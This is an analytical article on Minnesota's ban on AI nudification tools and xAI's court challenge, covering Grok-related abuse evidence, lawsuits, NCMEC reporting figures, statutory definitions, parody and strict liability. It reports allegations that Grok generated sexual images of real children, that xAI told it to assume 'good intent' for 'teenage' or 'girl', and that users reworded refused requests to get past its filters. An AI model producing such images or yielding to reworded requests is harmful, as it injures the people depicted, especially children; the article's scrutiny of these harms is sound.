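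The Internet Watch Foundation expresses the growth in videos, from 13 to 3,443, as 26,385 percent. The percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was small, but the increase is still alarming. The standard of evidence is also higher than in the Grok studies. According to the foundation's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, its staff assess every image and video against the threshold for criminal material. An AI-generated picture of a child in a swimsuit would generally not meet that threshold, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate would have counted it.

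But the foundation's totals count only the material it found, and they include more than nudification. Someone can also make an abuse video with AI by training a model on photographs of earlier victims or by generating a child who does not exist. Nobody knows how many of the 3,443 videos nudify identifiable children, the only kind Minnesota's ban would reach.

The foundation's other evidence links nudification to blackmail. Ellison's lawyers quote its account of a guide for pedophiles, which advised readers to nudify a child's photograph and use the result to blackmail the child. The guide's author claimed to have forced 13-year-old girls into sending real intimate images this way. The claim may be a false boast, but the method is plausible and requires only an ordinary photograph and a working tool. This kind of blackmail harms children before anyone publishes a picture.

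In the United States, companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, citing a document in the legislature's files, says that NCMEC had received more than 440,000 reports of such material made with generative AI "through June 2025." Its brief does not break the total down by company or type of conduct. Several reports may concern one user, and one report may concern many images, so the total is not a count of images or children. The figure supports the view that the problem is large, but it does not show how much of it comes from nudification, and it predates Grok's surge by six months.

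### What the lawsuits against xAI allege

Three groups of plaintiffs have sued over sexual images that they say people made with Grok. They have yet to prove their claims in court.

The earliest case is a class action on behalf of children, which the law firm Lieff Cabraser says it filed in federal court in California on March 16 (*LCHB Files Class Action on behalf of Minor Victims*, 2026). The firm alleges that xAI deliberately designed Grok to produce sexual content and advertised a "Spicy Mode" to attract users. It also alleges that xAI gave the model standing instructions to assume "good intent" when a user mentioned "teenage" or "girl." If the plaintiffs prove this last allegation, it would be much worse for xAI than evidence that determined users sometimes got past a filter.

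Lawyers for five child plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on July 7. Its gravest allegation, as summarized in Ars Technica's article *Lawsuit*, is that a girl's stepfather used Grok to make 7,000 sexually explicit images of her from one photograph, taken when she was 11. According to the complaint, xAI's safety system alerted NCMEC only after he entered a particularly violent request. He took his own life in March, after police found the images. The plaintiffs also accuse X and xAI of obstructing police investigations.

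Two families sued in federal court in Arkansas, one on July 23 and the other on July 29, each alleging that someone used Grok to make child sexual abuse material of a daughter under 15. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, a Labour member of Parliament who had criticized Musk alleges that Grok users made fake images of her drugged with chloroform and prepared for sexual assault. Her British lawsuit was public by June 3.

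Only the second Arkansas complaint was new when the Sussex statement came out, although the statement made all of these lawsuits sound new. The oldest was already four and a half months old, so the lawsuits did not come in a sudden wave. Their timing does not affect whether the allegations are true.

A handful of lawsuits cannot measure how common the abuse is, especially since few victims have the money, the evidence or the wish to sue. But the lawsuits describe identifiable people and particular pictures, which the image counts do not. The stepfather's case also shows why images and victims need separate counts. If the complaint is accurate, those 7,000 pictures are all of one child.

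### xAI's own numbers

On July 14, xAI sued a user in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. In the suit, it said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). xAI offers these figures as proof that it enforces its rules. Deepfake Watch, a newsletter on AI fakes, called this a "strange" record to cite.

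Both reactions are reasonable, because a company reports to NCMEC only when a user does something suspicious and the company notices. If the number of reports doubles, there may be twice as much abuse, or the company may be catching twice as large a share of it. A company that never looked would file no reports and so would appear to have no abuse. We can't separate these explanations without knowing how much abuse went undetected, which the 73,604 reports don't show.

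Not every report from xAI means that Grok produced a picture. In the Texas case, xAI says that Grok refused the man's requests and that he kept rewording them to get around its filters, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user*. If the company reports refused requests as well as completed images, some of its total represents abuse that the filters prevented. The total would count heavily against Grok if most of the reports concern images it delivered, and a breakdown of refused requests and completed images would show whether they do.

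The totals are also hard to reconcile. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley dated April 22, Fernández (2026), who heads xAI's government affairs for the Americas, wrote that the company had sent NCMEC over 135,000 reports in 2025 and "over 127,000" so far in 2026. That is more than 1,100 a day in 2026, triple the previous year's rate. But the 2026 figure xAI gave in July was more than 50,000 lower. A running total cannot shrink, so the two figures must count different things. Perhaps the July figure covers only reports connected with Grok, but Fernández does not say what the letter's total includes.

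According to Fernández's letter, NCMEC told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked information that would help the police. xAI then rebuilt its system and, by January 10, had resubmitted fuller reports on 28,255 users. xAI deserves credit for this, but police had been receiving thousands of reports that were less useful than they should have been. The letter also acknowledges that federal law imposes obligations on xAI, so its reporting is not voluntary.

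The arrests are the most persuasive of the three numbers, since police do not arrest people just because a filter has flagged them. There was about one arrest for every 300 reports, but this ratio is a poor measure of how many reports were sound. Some users will have generated several reports each, others live in countries where the police may not act, and investigations take months. The 244 arrests at least make it very difficult to argue that the abuse is hypothetical. They are not evidence about fake nudes of adults, which NCMEC does not handle, although adults appear in most of the images that the January studies counted.

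### What nobody has measured

The most important missing number for the lawsuit is the share of Grok's edits that are abusive. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65 percent figure does not measure this, because it includes images of invented people, consenting adults and people in swimsuits, and leaves out everything made in the app. Other research cannot supply the number either, because it examines only abusive cases. CIR's *Grok’d*, for instance, analyzed 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72 percent concerned women, which helps show whom abusive users target but not how common such requests are.

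A proper study would take a random sample of edits from X, the app and the website, and compare each result with the original photograph and the user's request. Researchers could then separate nudified pictures from restored family photographs and jokes about politicians. Consent would still be difficult to establish, because researchers cannot tell from a photograph who uploaded it or what the person in it agreed to.

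The number of victims is equally uncertain. Three million images might show a million people or a much smaller group of celebrities whose pictures users edited repeatedly. Nobody knows how many of the victims live in Minnesota, how many are children, or how many will ever find out. Nobody has established how often people who make these images share them, though much of the argument between xAI and the state concerns the difference between making and sharing.

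Outsiders could answer some of these questions with surveys, but xAI is best placed to measure the share of edits that are abusive, because the requests and original photographs pass through its systems.

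## Would the ban punish parodies and edited selfies?

Nobody has measured how many harmless pictures the ban would stop, but its wording shows which kinds are at risk. On August 5, four days after the ban took effect, Elizabeth Nolan Brown discussed some of them in her Reason newsletter on sex and technology. She thinks xAI should win its lawsuit.

Brown wants to stop people from using these services to digitally undress others without consent. Some users share the pictures to harass or embarrass the person, or pretend that the person undressed in front of them. But she argues that Minnesota's ban goes well beyond that, covering satirical, journalistic and artistic pictures, and even a picture of a shirtless man or somebody's inner thigh. It also covers pictures that people make of themselves or of somebody who agreed, so a service could break the law by letting you generate an image of yourself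 in a bikini.

Her two political examples come from Mike Masnick's article for Techdirt. One is a *South Park* parody with a fake video of Donald Trump wandering nude in a desert. The other is a fake picture Trump posted of himself, Vice President JD Vance and others swimming in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool. Brown also repeats Masnick's response to people who see the ban purely as child protection. He points out that sexual images of children are already illegal under state and federal law, and that the ban is not limited to children. Both statements are correct, but the ban does not protect children any less because it also protects adults.

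Most of Brown's reading matches the statute, but she overstates the ban's reach when she writes that it "sweeps in any use" of AI or other software to show anyone less than fully clothed. The ban does not apply to invented people, cartoons, body parts already visible in the original photograph, or programs that require real skill. A bare shoulder also does not count as an intimate part.

### Who could be punished

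The penalty falls on the platform, "not on individual users," as Ellison writes in his post. Brown's headline is that the ban "could punish people" over parodies and selfies, but the article itself is more accurate. The line beneath the headline refers to "services," and the examples all concern what a service may let its users do.

A separate bill would punish users. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114* (2026), dated three days before Governor Walz signed the ban, would make it a felony to intentionally nudify a picture of another person while knowing, or having reason to know, that the person did not consent. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison and a $4,000 fine. The bill copies the ban's definition of "nudify" word for word, but it would not cover selfies because it applies only to pictures of "another person." Legislators would have had little need for the bill if the ban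 already punished users.

FOX 9 made the same mistake as Reason's headline writer, reporting that the law prohibits "someone from accessing, downloading or using" a nudification app. Those verbs appear in the statute, but they describe what a provider must not allow a user to do.

The headline is partly right, because a provider can be an individual. *Nudification technology*, the nonpartisan summary by Davis and Pampuch (2026), describes the violator as "a company", but the Minnesota Legislature wrote "a person who owns or controls" the website, program or other service. A student who publishes a nudification program as a hobby is therefore a provider. The rule against advertising applies to any person, so it could cover an influencer paid to promote such an app.

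The ban's reach is less clear when somebody runs an image generator on a home computer, since that person is both the program's owner and its user. The ban forbids an owner to let "a user" nudify a picture, or to nudify one "on behalf of a user." Both phrases seem to refer to a user other than the owner, so the ban probably covers someone who makes fakes at a friend's request but not someone who makes them alone.

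### The person and the original picture

A provider breaks the law only if its service nudifies a picture, a term the Minnesota Legislature defined with several conditions. One is that the picture must show an "identifiable individual," meaning that the person depicted, or anybody else, can tell who it is from the image or from personal information displayed with it. A name in a caption is enough, and so is a tattoo that only the woman herself would recognize, which helps victims whose faces the user has cropped out. Politicians clearly meet this condition. A service may generate nudes of a woman the program invented without breaking this law, because she is not an identifiable individual.

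The picture must also show an intimate part "not depicted in an original unaltered image or video" of that person. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office gives the example of someone who goes topless in public. The ban doesn't apply to a photograph of her, but it does apply to a program that bares the breasts of someone who chose to cover them.

The condition produces some odd results. Suppose a surgeon uses AI to show a patient how she might look after breast reconstruction. The ban does not apply if the surgeon starts from a clinical photograph of her bare chest, because the breast was already in the original, but it probably applies if the photograph shows her in a sweater.

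Restored family photographs are another example. The state's lawyers call it "undisputed" that the ban does not reach them, and that must be true of nearly all of them. But suppose a woman has a snapshot of her grandmother at the beach with the lower half torn off, and she asks a program to fill in the rest. The restored picture will show thighs that the surviving part does not. Under the ban's literal wording, the program has nudified her grandmother, though Ellison seems very unlikely to sue over it.

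A more important uncertainty is how the ban applies to images made from a written prompt alone. The ban covers images that a program has "generated" as well as those it has "altered," but in either case someone must compare the result with an original image of the person. If the user supplied no photograph, it is unclear which image is the original.

"An original" could mean any photograph of that person. There are plenty of pictures of Trump in a suit, so a shirtless Trump would show something that "an original" does not. Or the phrase could require a particular photograph that the program worked from. The state's topless example fits the second reading better because it involves a program nudifying a photograph, but the brief does not address the point directly.

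If the ban applied only to uploaded photographs, it would spare many jokes about politicians and still protect most private people. Image generators have learned famous faces from their training data, so a user can get a picture of a president by typing his name, but a user who wants a fake nude of a classmate has to upload her photograph. The narrower ban would give less protection to actresses and singers, who were the usual targets on the deepfake sites that Deeptrace studied in 2019.

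### A definition from the law on sexual touching

The argument about swimsuits comes from the phrase "intimate part." The ban uses the definition in Minnesota's law on criminal sexual conduct, which the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) gives as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being."

That list makes good sense for crimes of touching, because a stranger who puts a hand on someone's inner thigh has done something seriously wrong even if the thigh is clothed. But inner thighs are an ordinary sight at any swimming pool. By applying the same list to pictures, the legislature covered many images of people in swimwear and sportswear that nobody would call nude.

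The borrowed definition also leaves unclear whether a photograph of a fully dressed woman "depicts" her breasts, because in the law on touching a body part remains intimate under clothes. The Minnesota Legislature's *609.3451 Criminal Sexual Conduct in the Fifth Degree* makes it a crime to remove "clothing covering the complainant's intimate parts." For the ban to work, the clothed photograph must not count as depicting her breasts. Otherwise, a program that undressed her would add nothing the original lacked, and the ban would not cover nudification. "Depict" therefore has to mean that the part is at least partly visible. A photograph of someone in a bikini or swimming briefs meets that test because the inner thigh is bare, but a photograph of someone in knee-length swimming shorts generally does not.

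The Minnesota Attorney General's Office has confirmed much of what Brown wrote about swimsuits. xAI objected that the ban covers pictures without any nudity. The office answered that the ban's purpose is to stop programs from showing intimate parts that people "did not themselves choose to present to the world" in a particular image, whether or not the image counts as nude. It compared a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a fully clothed person whom a program puts into one, and said the ban "only reaches the latter."

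There is a decent case for their position. A woman who finds that a colleague has edited a photo to put her in a bikini may well feel humiliated, even though she wears one on vacation, because the colleague made the choice for her. Many of the Grok edits that caused the outcry in January were of this kind. But this reasoning doesn't justify applying the ban when she chooses the edit herself.

It is less clear whether the ban covers men's bare chests. Its phrase "breast of a human being" is not limited to women, and Brown and xAI both take it to include a shirtless man. Minnesota could have avoided the question by using a definition it already had in a law concerning minors. The Minnesota Legislature's *617.292 Definitions* describes nudity mainly as showing the genitals, pubic area or buttocks without a fully opaque covering, or the *female* breast exposed below the top of the nipple. That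 definition excludes most ordinary swimsuits and all bare male chests.

The state's lawyers do not say outright that a man's chest counts as an "intimate part." In a footnote, they call the term's meaning a question of Minnesota law, on which the state's supreme court might adopt a narrower reading. They suggest that the federal court ask it to decide if existing state law gives no clear answer. That would be sensible, but because the question was still open when the ban took effect, a provider could not know whether it had to stop its tool from removing men's shirts in images.

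### How the definition changed

The sponsors' first draft used a narrower list of body parts. *Minnesota House Bill HF1606* (Minnesota Legislature, 2025), filed in February 2025, and its Senate companion, *SF 1119* (Minnesota Legislature, 2025), took their definition from section 604.32, which lets people sue over the spread of sexual deepfakes. That definition covers, broadly, the genitals, pubic area, anus and exposed nipples. It leaves out the inner thigh and buttocks, so an ordinary bikini picture would not have met it.

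In April 2025 the Minnesota Legislature revised the Senate bill to use the list from the touching law. The House bill adopted the same list in March 2026, as the Minnesota Legislature's *H. F. No. 1606* (2026) shows. Neither text includes a reason for the change. The drafters may have wanted to cover the bikini edits, but the Grok scandal cannot have prompted the Senate revision, which came about nine months earlier.

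The first draft was much wider than the final law in another respect. It treated a picture as nudified if it revealed an intimate part that the original did not show or if it was a sufficiently realistic depiction, so even a crude and obvious fake would have counted if it met the first condition. The April 2025 version, which also brought swimsuits into the bill, replaced that "or" with "and." Every nudified picture then had to be realistic, which excluded cartoons.

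The House amendment of March 2026 added the technical-skill exemption and the rule against advertising. The definition of an identifiable individual came later. By then the bill was more precise about who and what it covered, but legislators had not restored the narrower list of body parts.

### What the technical-skill exemption saves

The ban does not apply to a service that requires "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" from the user. The state uses this exception to answer several of xAI's examples, because it leaves people free to make the same picture by other means.

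The exemption depends on what the service generally requires of its users. A professional illustrator who spends a day refining requests to Grok Imagine does not benefit from the exemption, because a beginner can get a nudified picture from the same program in seconds. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes xAI's statement that it designed the product "so that anyone can use it."

The exemption weakens Brown's *South Park* example. A television studio can hire specialists, and if they used programs that only specialists can operate, the makers of those programs are exempt however realistic the naked president looks. The example is stronger if a viewer at home makes the same joke with Grok, so the ban treats a joke more favorably when a studio makes it than when an amateur does.

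Ellison's lawyers offer Photoshop as a lawful alternative. Since 2023, however, Photoshop has had a feature that fills in part of a picture from a written request. If that feature would put a clothed man into a Speedo, it is hard to say that the program requires skill for the task, even though its older tools do. A court might consider each feature separately or treat Photoshop as one program, and the statute does not settle which is correct.

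### Seven pictures

The table applies these conditions to some examples. In every row except the last, an automatic tool such as Grok Imagine makes the picture. "Covered" means that the provider has broken the law, not the user or anyone who merely posts the result.

| Picture | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump shirtless in the reflecting pool | Disputed | A man's chest may or may not be a "breast," and the two sides disagree about whether the realism requirement excludes the joke. |
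| Two governors as sumo wrestlers | Disputed | Wrestlers' loincloths expose the buttocks and inner thighs, which are certainly intimate parts, so realism is the main issue. |
| An adult's realistic nude edit of their own clothed photo | Covered | Consent makes no difference under the definition. |
| A shopper's photo, taken in ordinary clothes, edited to show a bikini | Covered | The new picture shows the inner thigh and the original did not. The state says the same of a Speedo. |
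| A cartoon of a naked politician | Not covered | No reasonable person would think that a drawn body part belongs to him. |
| A realistic fake nude of a classmate | Covered | It meets every condition. |
| The same fake, made by hand in a program that requires real skill | Not covered | The technical-skill exemption applies. |

The sumo wrestlers are Governor J.D. Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie, the former governor of New Jersey, according to Gizmodo. Their picture is a better example for xAI than the reflecting pool picture because it shows their thighs and buttocks. If the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that men do not have breasts for the purposes of this law, Trump's picture might fall outside the ban, provided that it showed nothing below the waist, but the ruling would not exclude thighs and buttocks.

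No court has decided any of these cases. The appeals court suspended the ban on October 2 in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

### Edited selfies

Edited selfies are the easiest cases to interpret, because the ban's definition doesn't depend on who made the picture or whether the person in it agreed. The state would also find it hardest to justify banning them. Read literally, the ban would even let a woman sue a provider for editing her photo at her own request, though she would have trouble showing that it had injured her.

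The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that she does not need the program, because an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and an adult who wants one of a partner can ask for it. "The end result is the same," the office argues in its brief, and the ban only rules out one way of getting the picture. The office takes an analogy from *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, a 2024 appeals court decision about software that breaks the copy protection on DVDs. The plaintiffs argued that the federal law against such software would stop a fifth-grade teacher from extracting film clips for a lesson. The court was not persuaded, because the teacher could play the same clips on a DVD player by fast-forwarding to them.

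The analogy works quite well for somebody who wants a nude photograph of herself as she is. It works badly for the shopper, who wants to see a swimsuit she does not own, and worse for a patient who wants to see the result of next month's operation, which no camera can photograph yet. In *Green*, the children could watch the same film either way. Here, the picture the user wants may exist only if a program makes it, since she may not be able to draw it herself.

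The shopper's bikini picture is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, because she has no reason to complain and Ellison has more serious cases to pursue. But in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about a ban on videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot make an overbroad law constitutional by promising to use it responsibly. A provider also has to decide in advance which requests to refuse, and it cannot rely on every future attorney general to enforce the law sensibly.

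### Does the realism requirement protect parody?

The state answers the parody objection differently, by denying that the ban covers parody at all. In a July 31 brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that the ban "implicitly exempts parody and satire." Two weeks later, in its main brief, the office dropped "implicitly" and argued that the ban "fully" exempts them. The statute did not change between the two briefs, and it does not contain the word "parody" or "satire."

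The state's lawyers argue that the ban's realism requirement excludes parodies. The ban covers a picture only if it looks real enough to convince a reasonable person that the body part "belongs to" the person shown. A parody, they say, is by definition something that nobody could reasonably take as stating actual facts.

The definition of parody comes from *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), by way of a later libel case, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). The magazine had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The Supreme Court ruled that Falwell could not collect damages for his distress, in part because no reader could have taken the story as fact. Minnesota's reliance on the decision is slightly surprising, because it gave strong protection to cruel jokes about public figures.

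In those cases the question was whether people would believe a claim about what somebody did, but the ban's test concerns a body part. A viewer may be certain that Pritzker and Christie have never met in a sumo ring and still think the thighs look like theirs, because the heads fit the bodies, the skin tones match, and nothing looks pasted on.

The state's lawyers also cite *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, in which a federal judge treated a YouTuber's parody videos as outside that law for much the same reason. But the election law concerns fakes that a reasonable person would take for somebody's real speech or conduct, and viewers who recognize a parody know that the politician did not say those words. The nudification ban does not refer to conduct, though its drafters could have written it that way.

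Much therefore depends on the words "belongs to," which are ambiguous because a computer-generated body part does not literally belong to anyone. They might mean that a viewer would take the picture for a genuine photograph of the person's body. If so, the state is right, and the ban does not cover an obvious joke. Or they might mean that a viewer would attribute the body part to this person rather than to someone else, in which case the ban does cover a realistic joke. The second reading is plausible because many deepfakes put a victim's face on a pornographic performer's body, and they deceive people about whose body it is.

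Brown does not draw this distinction, and her paraphrase weakens her case by making the law sound less restrictive of parody than its actual wording is. In Reason she writes that the requirement covers images realistic enough that a reasonable person "might not know it was a fake." Under that test, the ban probably would not cover her *South Park* example, because everybody knows that the president did not wander naked through a desert for a comedy show.

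The first reading, under which the ban does not cover images that viewers know are fake, would help the state in court but could weaken the ban's protection for victims. For example, a boy might nudify a photograph of a girl in his class, pass it around at lunch, and tell everyone which app he used. Under this reading, the ban might not protect the girl, because everyone who saw the picture knew it was fake.

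The difficulty is greater because the state insists that the injury happens when the program makes the picture. At that moment the only viewer is the user, who asked for the picture and knows it is fake. So the "reasonable person" has to be an imaginary viewer who doesn't know where the picture came from. But that viewer also wouldn't know if a picture came from a comedy show, and wouldn't have read the caption explaining the joke.

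A court might accept a compromise in which the imaginary viewer judges from the picture alone whether it might be a real photograph. Anybody would probably see a picture of two governors grappling in a ring in loincloths as a joke, but not a picture of a girl undressed in her bedroom. This is probably the best reading available to Minnesota, since the ban would still cover the picture of the classmate but not the one of the sumo wrestlers. It doesn't quite fit the statute's wording, under which the viewer's belief about the body part matters, not their belief about the scene. But courts often stretch a text somewhat further than that to avoid striking it down.

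Even then, the ban would not "fully" exempt parody and satire. Some satire works because it looks plausible. Suppose that a politician campaigns against nude beaches, and an opponent generates an ordinary-looking picture of him sunbathing on one. The joke is in the contrast with his speeches, so a viewer who didn't know about them would believe that he was on the beach and that the body was his. The objection that this is deception and not satire has some force if the opponent posts the picture without a label, and less if the caption says plainly that it is fake. But the provider would be equally liable in both cases, because the program made the picture before anybody wrote the caption.

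The state's main brief is also inconsistent on this. In it, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office first says that xAI is "wrong about the statute's application" to pictures of politicians in the reflecting pool and in a "boxing ring," which apparently means the sumo match. Three pages later, the office says that another of xAI's examples, a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman, is "perfectly acceptable so long as" nobody uses an automatic tool to make it. It then says that the ban exempts parody altogether.

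If the ban exempts parody, Grok may produce the strongman freely, without any such condition. If the strongman does need the condition, then presumably so does Trump in the pool. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and they may properly offer a judge two routes to the same result. But an xAI engineer deciding whether to block the strongman would find conflicting answers in the same brief.

Ellison's lawyers have one good procedural point. When a company challenges a law as written, the court must consider any narrower reading the enforcing agency has proposed. The attorney general has told a federal court in writing that the ban does not apply to parody, so it would be awkward for him to sue later over a parody like the one with the sumo wrestlers.

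That assurance comes from only one of the people who can enforce the ban. The Minnesota Legislature also let anyone a service has nudified sue, and these plaintiffs need not accept what Ellison's lawyers told a judge. The ban gives courts jurisdiction over these suits if either party lives in Minnesota. Pritzker and Christie would probably fail to meet that requirement, but a Minnesota legislator who disliked a picture of himself in a loincloth would meet it. A judge would then have to decide whether the thighs in the picture appeared to be his.

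## Should a provider pay when users get past its safeguards?

Suppose xAI trains a filter to refuse nudification requests and pays people to watch for failures. A user then finds an odd wording that the filter misses, and Grok Imagine generates a fake nude image of his neighbor. Under the ban, xAI has broken the law, even though it did not know about the image and had tried to prevent it.

This is strict liability, because the ban doesn't require the provider to be at fault. Similarly, a company that blasts rock with dynamite usually pays for the neighbors' broken windows however carefully it worked. But most liability requires some degree of fault. The person must have intended the harm, known about it, ignored a serious risk they saw (recklessness), or failed to take reasonable care (negligence).

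The ban also has no safe harbor. Copyright law's safe harbor generally protects websites from owing damages for what their users upload if the websites meet certain conditions, such as removing a pirated film when its owner complains. A provider of an image generator cannot get similar protection under the ban, whatever precautions it takes.

A court could perhaps soften the rule that forbids a provider to "allow" a user to nudify a picture, because in ordinary English a company does not allow what it has taken steps to prevent. But the ban separately forbids a provider to nudify a picture on a user's behalf, which is a fair description of what Grok does, and that part has no similar word for a court to interpret. Ellison's lawyers have not proposed the softer reading either. They offered the court a narrow interpretation to protect parody, but defended strict liability instead of offering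 one to protect careful companies.

Before he had seen the lawsuit, Ellison told Fortune (2026) that there are many worthy debates about AI policy and "This is not one of them." He is right about whether people should make fake nudes of their neighbors, but much less so about who should pay when a filter fails.

### What the penalties could add up to

The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. One lawsuit against xAI alleges that a man made 7,000 explicit pictures of his stepdaughter with Grok. If someone in Minnesota did the same while the ban was in force, and each picture counted as one use, the provider could face a penalty of up to $3.5 billion for one customer's conduct.

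The real number of violations could be higher or lower. A man who downloads an app and makes a picture with it has arguably accessed, downloaded and used it, and it is unclear whether he has caused one violation or three. One request may also produce several pictures.

All these figures are maximums. MPR News' *Despite lawsuit, Minnesota's nudification law is in effect* (2026) says that the law would impose "a $500,000 fine" each time a person uses the technology, but Kosseff correctly writes in Lawfare that the attorney general could seek *up to* that amount. A judge would set the actual figure. In *State v. Alpine Air Products* (1992), a case about false claims for air purifiers, the Minnesota Court of Appeals considered factors such as the seller's good or bad faith, the injury to the public and the seller's ability to pay. A court would probably consider similar factors here, so even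 if safeguards do not excuse a provider, they could reduce what it owes, perhaps to very little. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and a penalty of billions against a company with a good filter would clearly be open to challenge on that ground.

A judge's discretion to impose a smaller penalty makes the possible total less frightening, but a provider has to decide whether to offer its product in Minnesota before it knows whether a judge would charge it $500 or $500,000 per picture. A cautious lawyer will plan for the larger number. The maximum penalty for one picture would bankrupt a student who publishes a program as a hobby.

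Suppose, to take invented numbers, that Minnesotans make 10,000 attempts at nudification with one service in a year. A filter that stops 90 percent of them lets 1,000 through, so the maximum penalty is $500 million. Stopping 99.9 percent lets ten through and cuts the maximum to $5 million. The provider therefore has a strong incentive to build the better filter, which is what the ban's supporters want. But it could still owe up to $5 million, and the only sure way to avoid any penalty is to stop editing photographs of people or leave the state.

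The people in the pictures can also sue for damages, and the $500,000 figure does not apply to their claims. Damages normally depend on the injury, so a woman who had to stop working and pay for therapy would ask for more than one who was briefly annoyed. Under the ban's strict liability, she has to prove only that a company's service made the picture. This probably matters more to her than to the attorney general, who has investigators and can demand documents. Without strict liability, she would have to find out what the company knew about its own filter, and the company might be in another country and not respond to her.

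### Techdirt and the law that survived

In a July 30 article for Techdirt, Mike Masnick supports xAI's lawsuit while condemning the company. He complains, among other things, that a badly drafted law does nothing to help people shun Grok and instead lets Musk "act like a First Amendment martyr."

His legal argument rests on *State v. Casillas*, in which Minnesota's law against sharing private sexual images survived strict scrutiny. Masnick quotes the court's reasons at length:

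- The law defined the forbidden images precisely, and applied only if the person sharing one knew or reasonably should have known that its subject expected privacy.
- The person had to share the image intentionally. Accidental, negligent and even reckless sharing was lawful.
- Seven exemptions protected, among others, doctors, journalists, scientists and artists.
- The subject had not consented.
- The law covered only private speech.

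He considers consent and intent the most important of these, and the nudification ban requires neither. It has no exemption for medicine, journalism or science, and its technical-skill exemption is about how somebody makes a picture, not why.

The comparison is damaging but imperfect. *Casillas* was about a criminal law, and people expect the state to prove more to convict someone than to collect a civil penalty from a company. The court also explained why a particular set of limits was enough, but did not hold that every law on intimate images must contain all of them. One of those limits was fairly lenient, since the state had to prove only that the defendant should have known about the subject's expectation of privacy. *Casillas* would give some support to a rule that made providers pay for pictures they should have prevented, but Minnesota's rule is stricter.

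### What the First Amendment requires a provider to know

Kosseff takes a similar but more cautious view. He told MPR News in July that a provider faces liability whether or not it knew what a user was doing, "or even tried to stop the use." He worries about a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech because they fear punishment for something similar.

Kosseff also asked whose speech is at stake when a person uses AI. It could be the company's, the user's, or nobody's, in which case the right would belong to the people who want to see the result. The Supreme Court has for decades recognized a right to receive information. Kosseff guessed that courts would protect some combination of companies, users and viewers, and would take years to work it out. If users and viewers have rights of their own, a court has to consider the lawful pictures that a nervous provider refuses to make,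 even if the court has no sympathy for the provider.

In his Lawfare article of November 4, Kosseff returned to the question of the provider's state of mind, which the appeal may settle.

The classic case is *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, even if he didn't know what was in it. Obscene books had no constitutional protection, but the Court reasoned that a bookseller who could be jailed for the contents of any book would sell only those he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones.

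xAI relies on two later decisions. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages, some of which she found terrifying. Colorado convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would have seen them as threats. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Threats of violence are unprotected, but the state had to show that he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats. Otherwise people would avoid lawful speech for fear of misjudging how it sounded.

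The other case, *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992), may matter more, because it comes from the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. Missouri had restricted the sale and rental of violent videos to minors without requiring that the dealer know what a tape contained. The court struck down the law, partly for that reason, and wrote that any law that chills First Amendment rights must have a knowledge element. Eighth Circuit panels normally have to follow the court's earlier decisions, so Minnesota must either distinguish this one or show that the ban chills nothing the First Amendment protects.

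These cases also weaken the state's argument that the ban is plainly valid when it applies to sexual images of children, which the First Amendment does not protect. Obscenity and threats are unprotected too, yet the Supreme Court required proof of a guilty mind for obscenity in *Smith* and for threats in *Counterman*. In *Ferber*, the child pornography decision on which the state relies, the Court likewise wrote that criminal responsibility requires some element of knowledge or intent.

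The state could use the word "criminal" to distinguish its ban, which imposes only civil liability, but the distinction offers limited help. Libel is also a civil matter, and in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the Supreme Court ruled that states may not hold a publisher liable for defamation without proof of some fault. A company would also probably fear a civil penalty of $500,000 at least as much as a bookseller feared a short stay in jail.

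A better distinction for the state is that Grok makes the picture itself, while booksellers and video dealers supply works that other people made. It therefore seems less unfair to hold xAI responsible for the result. Checking is also easier for xAI than it was for the bookseller, because software can inspect every request and image in a moment, although it will make mistakes. If courts treat the image as xAI's product, *Smith* and *Webster* seem less relevant. But if the image is xAI's product in the sense that a novel is a publisher's, the company gains free speech rights of its own, which the state denies it has.

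### Why supporters reject a knowledge test

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers xAI's objection to strict liability in one paragraph that cites no cases. The office argues that xAI evidently knows how to identify and count illegal uses of Grok but has not stopped them, so it cannot "play the proverbial ostrich" and disclaim the natural consequences of technology it created.

If the law punished only providers that knew about nudified pictures, it would give them a reason not to look. A company would lose its defense by examining its output, so the safest legal course would be to keep no records and employ nobody to check.

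That is a good argument against requiring actual knowledge, but courts have other tests. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company that deliberately avoided confirming what it suspected as if it had known. Recklessness, the test in *Counterman*, would also cover a provider that saw the risk and ignored it. The ban goes further and punishes even a provider that tried as hard as it could to find the risk.

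Strict liability can also discourage providers from looking for misuse. Every nudified picture that a provider finds in its own records is evidence of a violation that can carry a penalty of up to $500,000. In its brief, the state treats xAI's reports of suspected child abuse material as a sign that "Something is wrong." The state is probably right, but a company that reads the brief may decide to detect and report no more than federal law requires.

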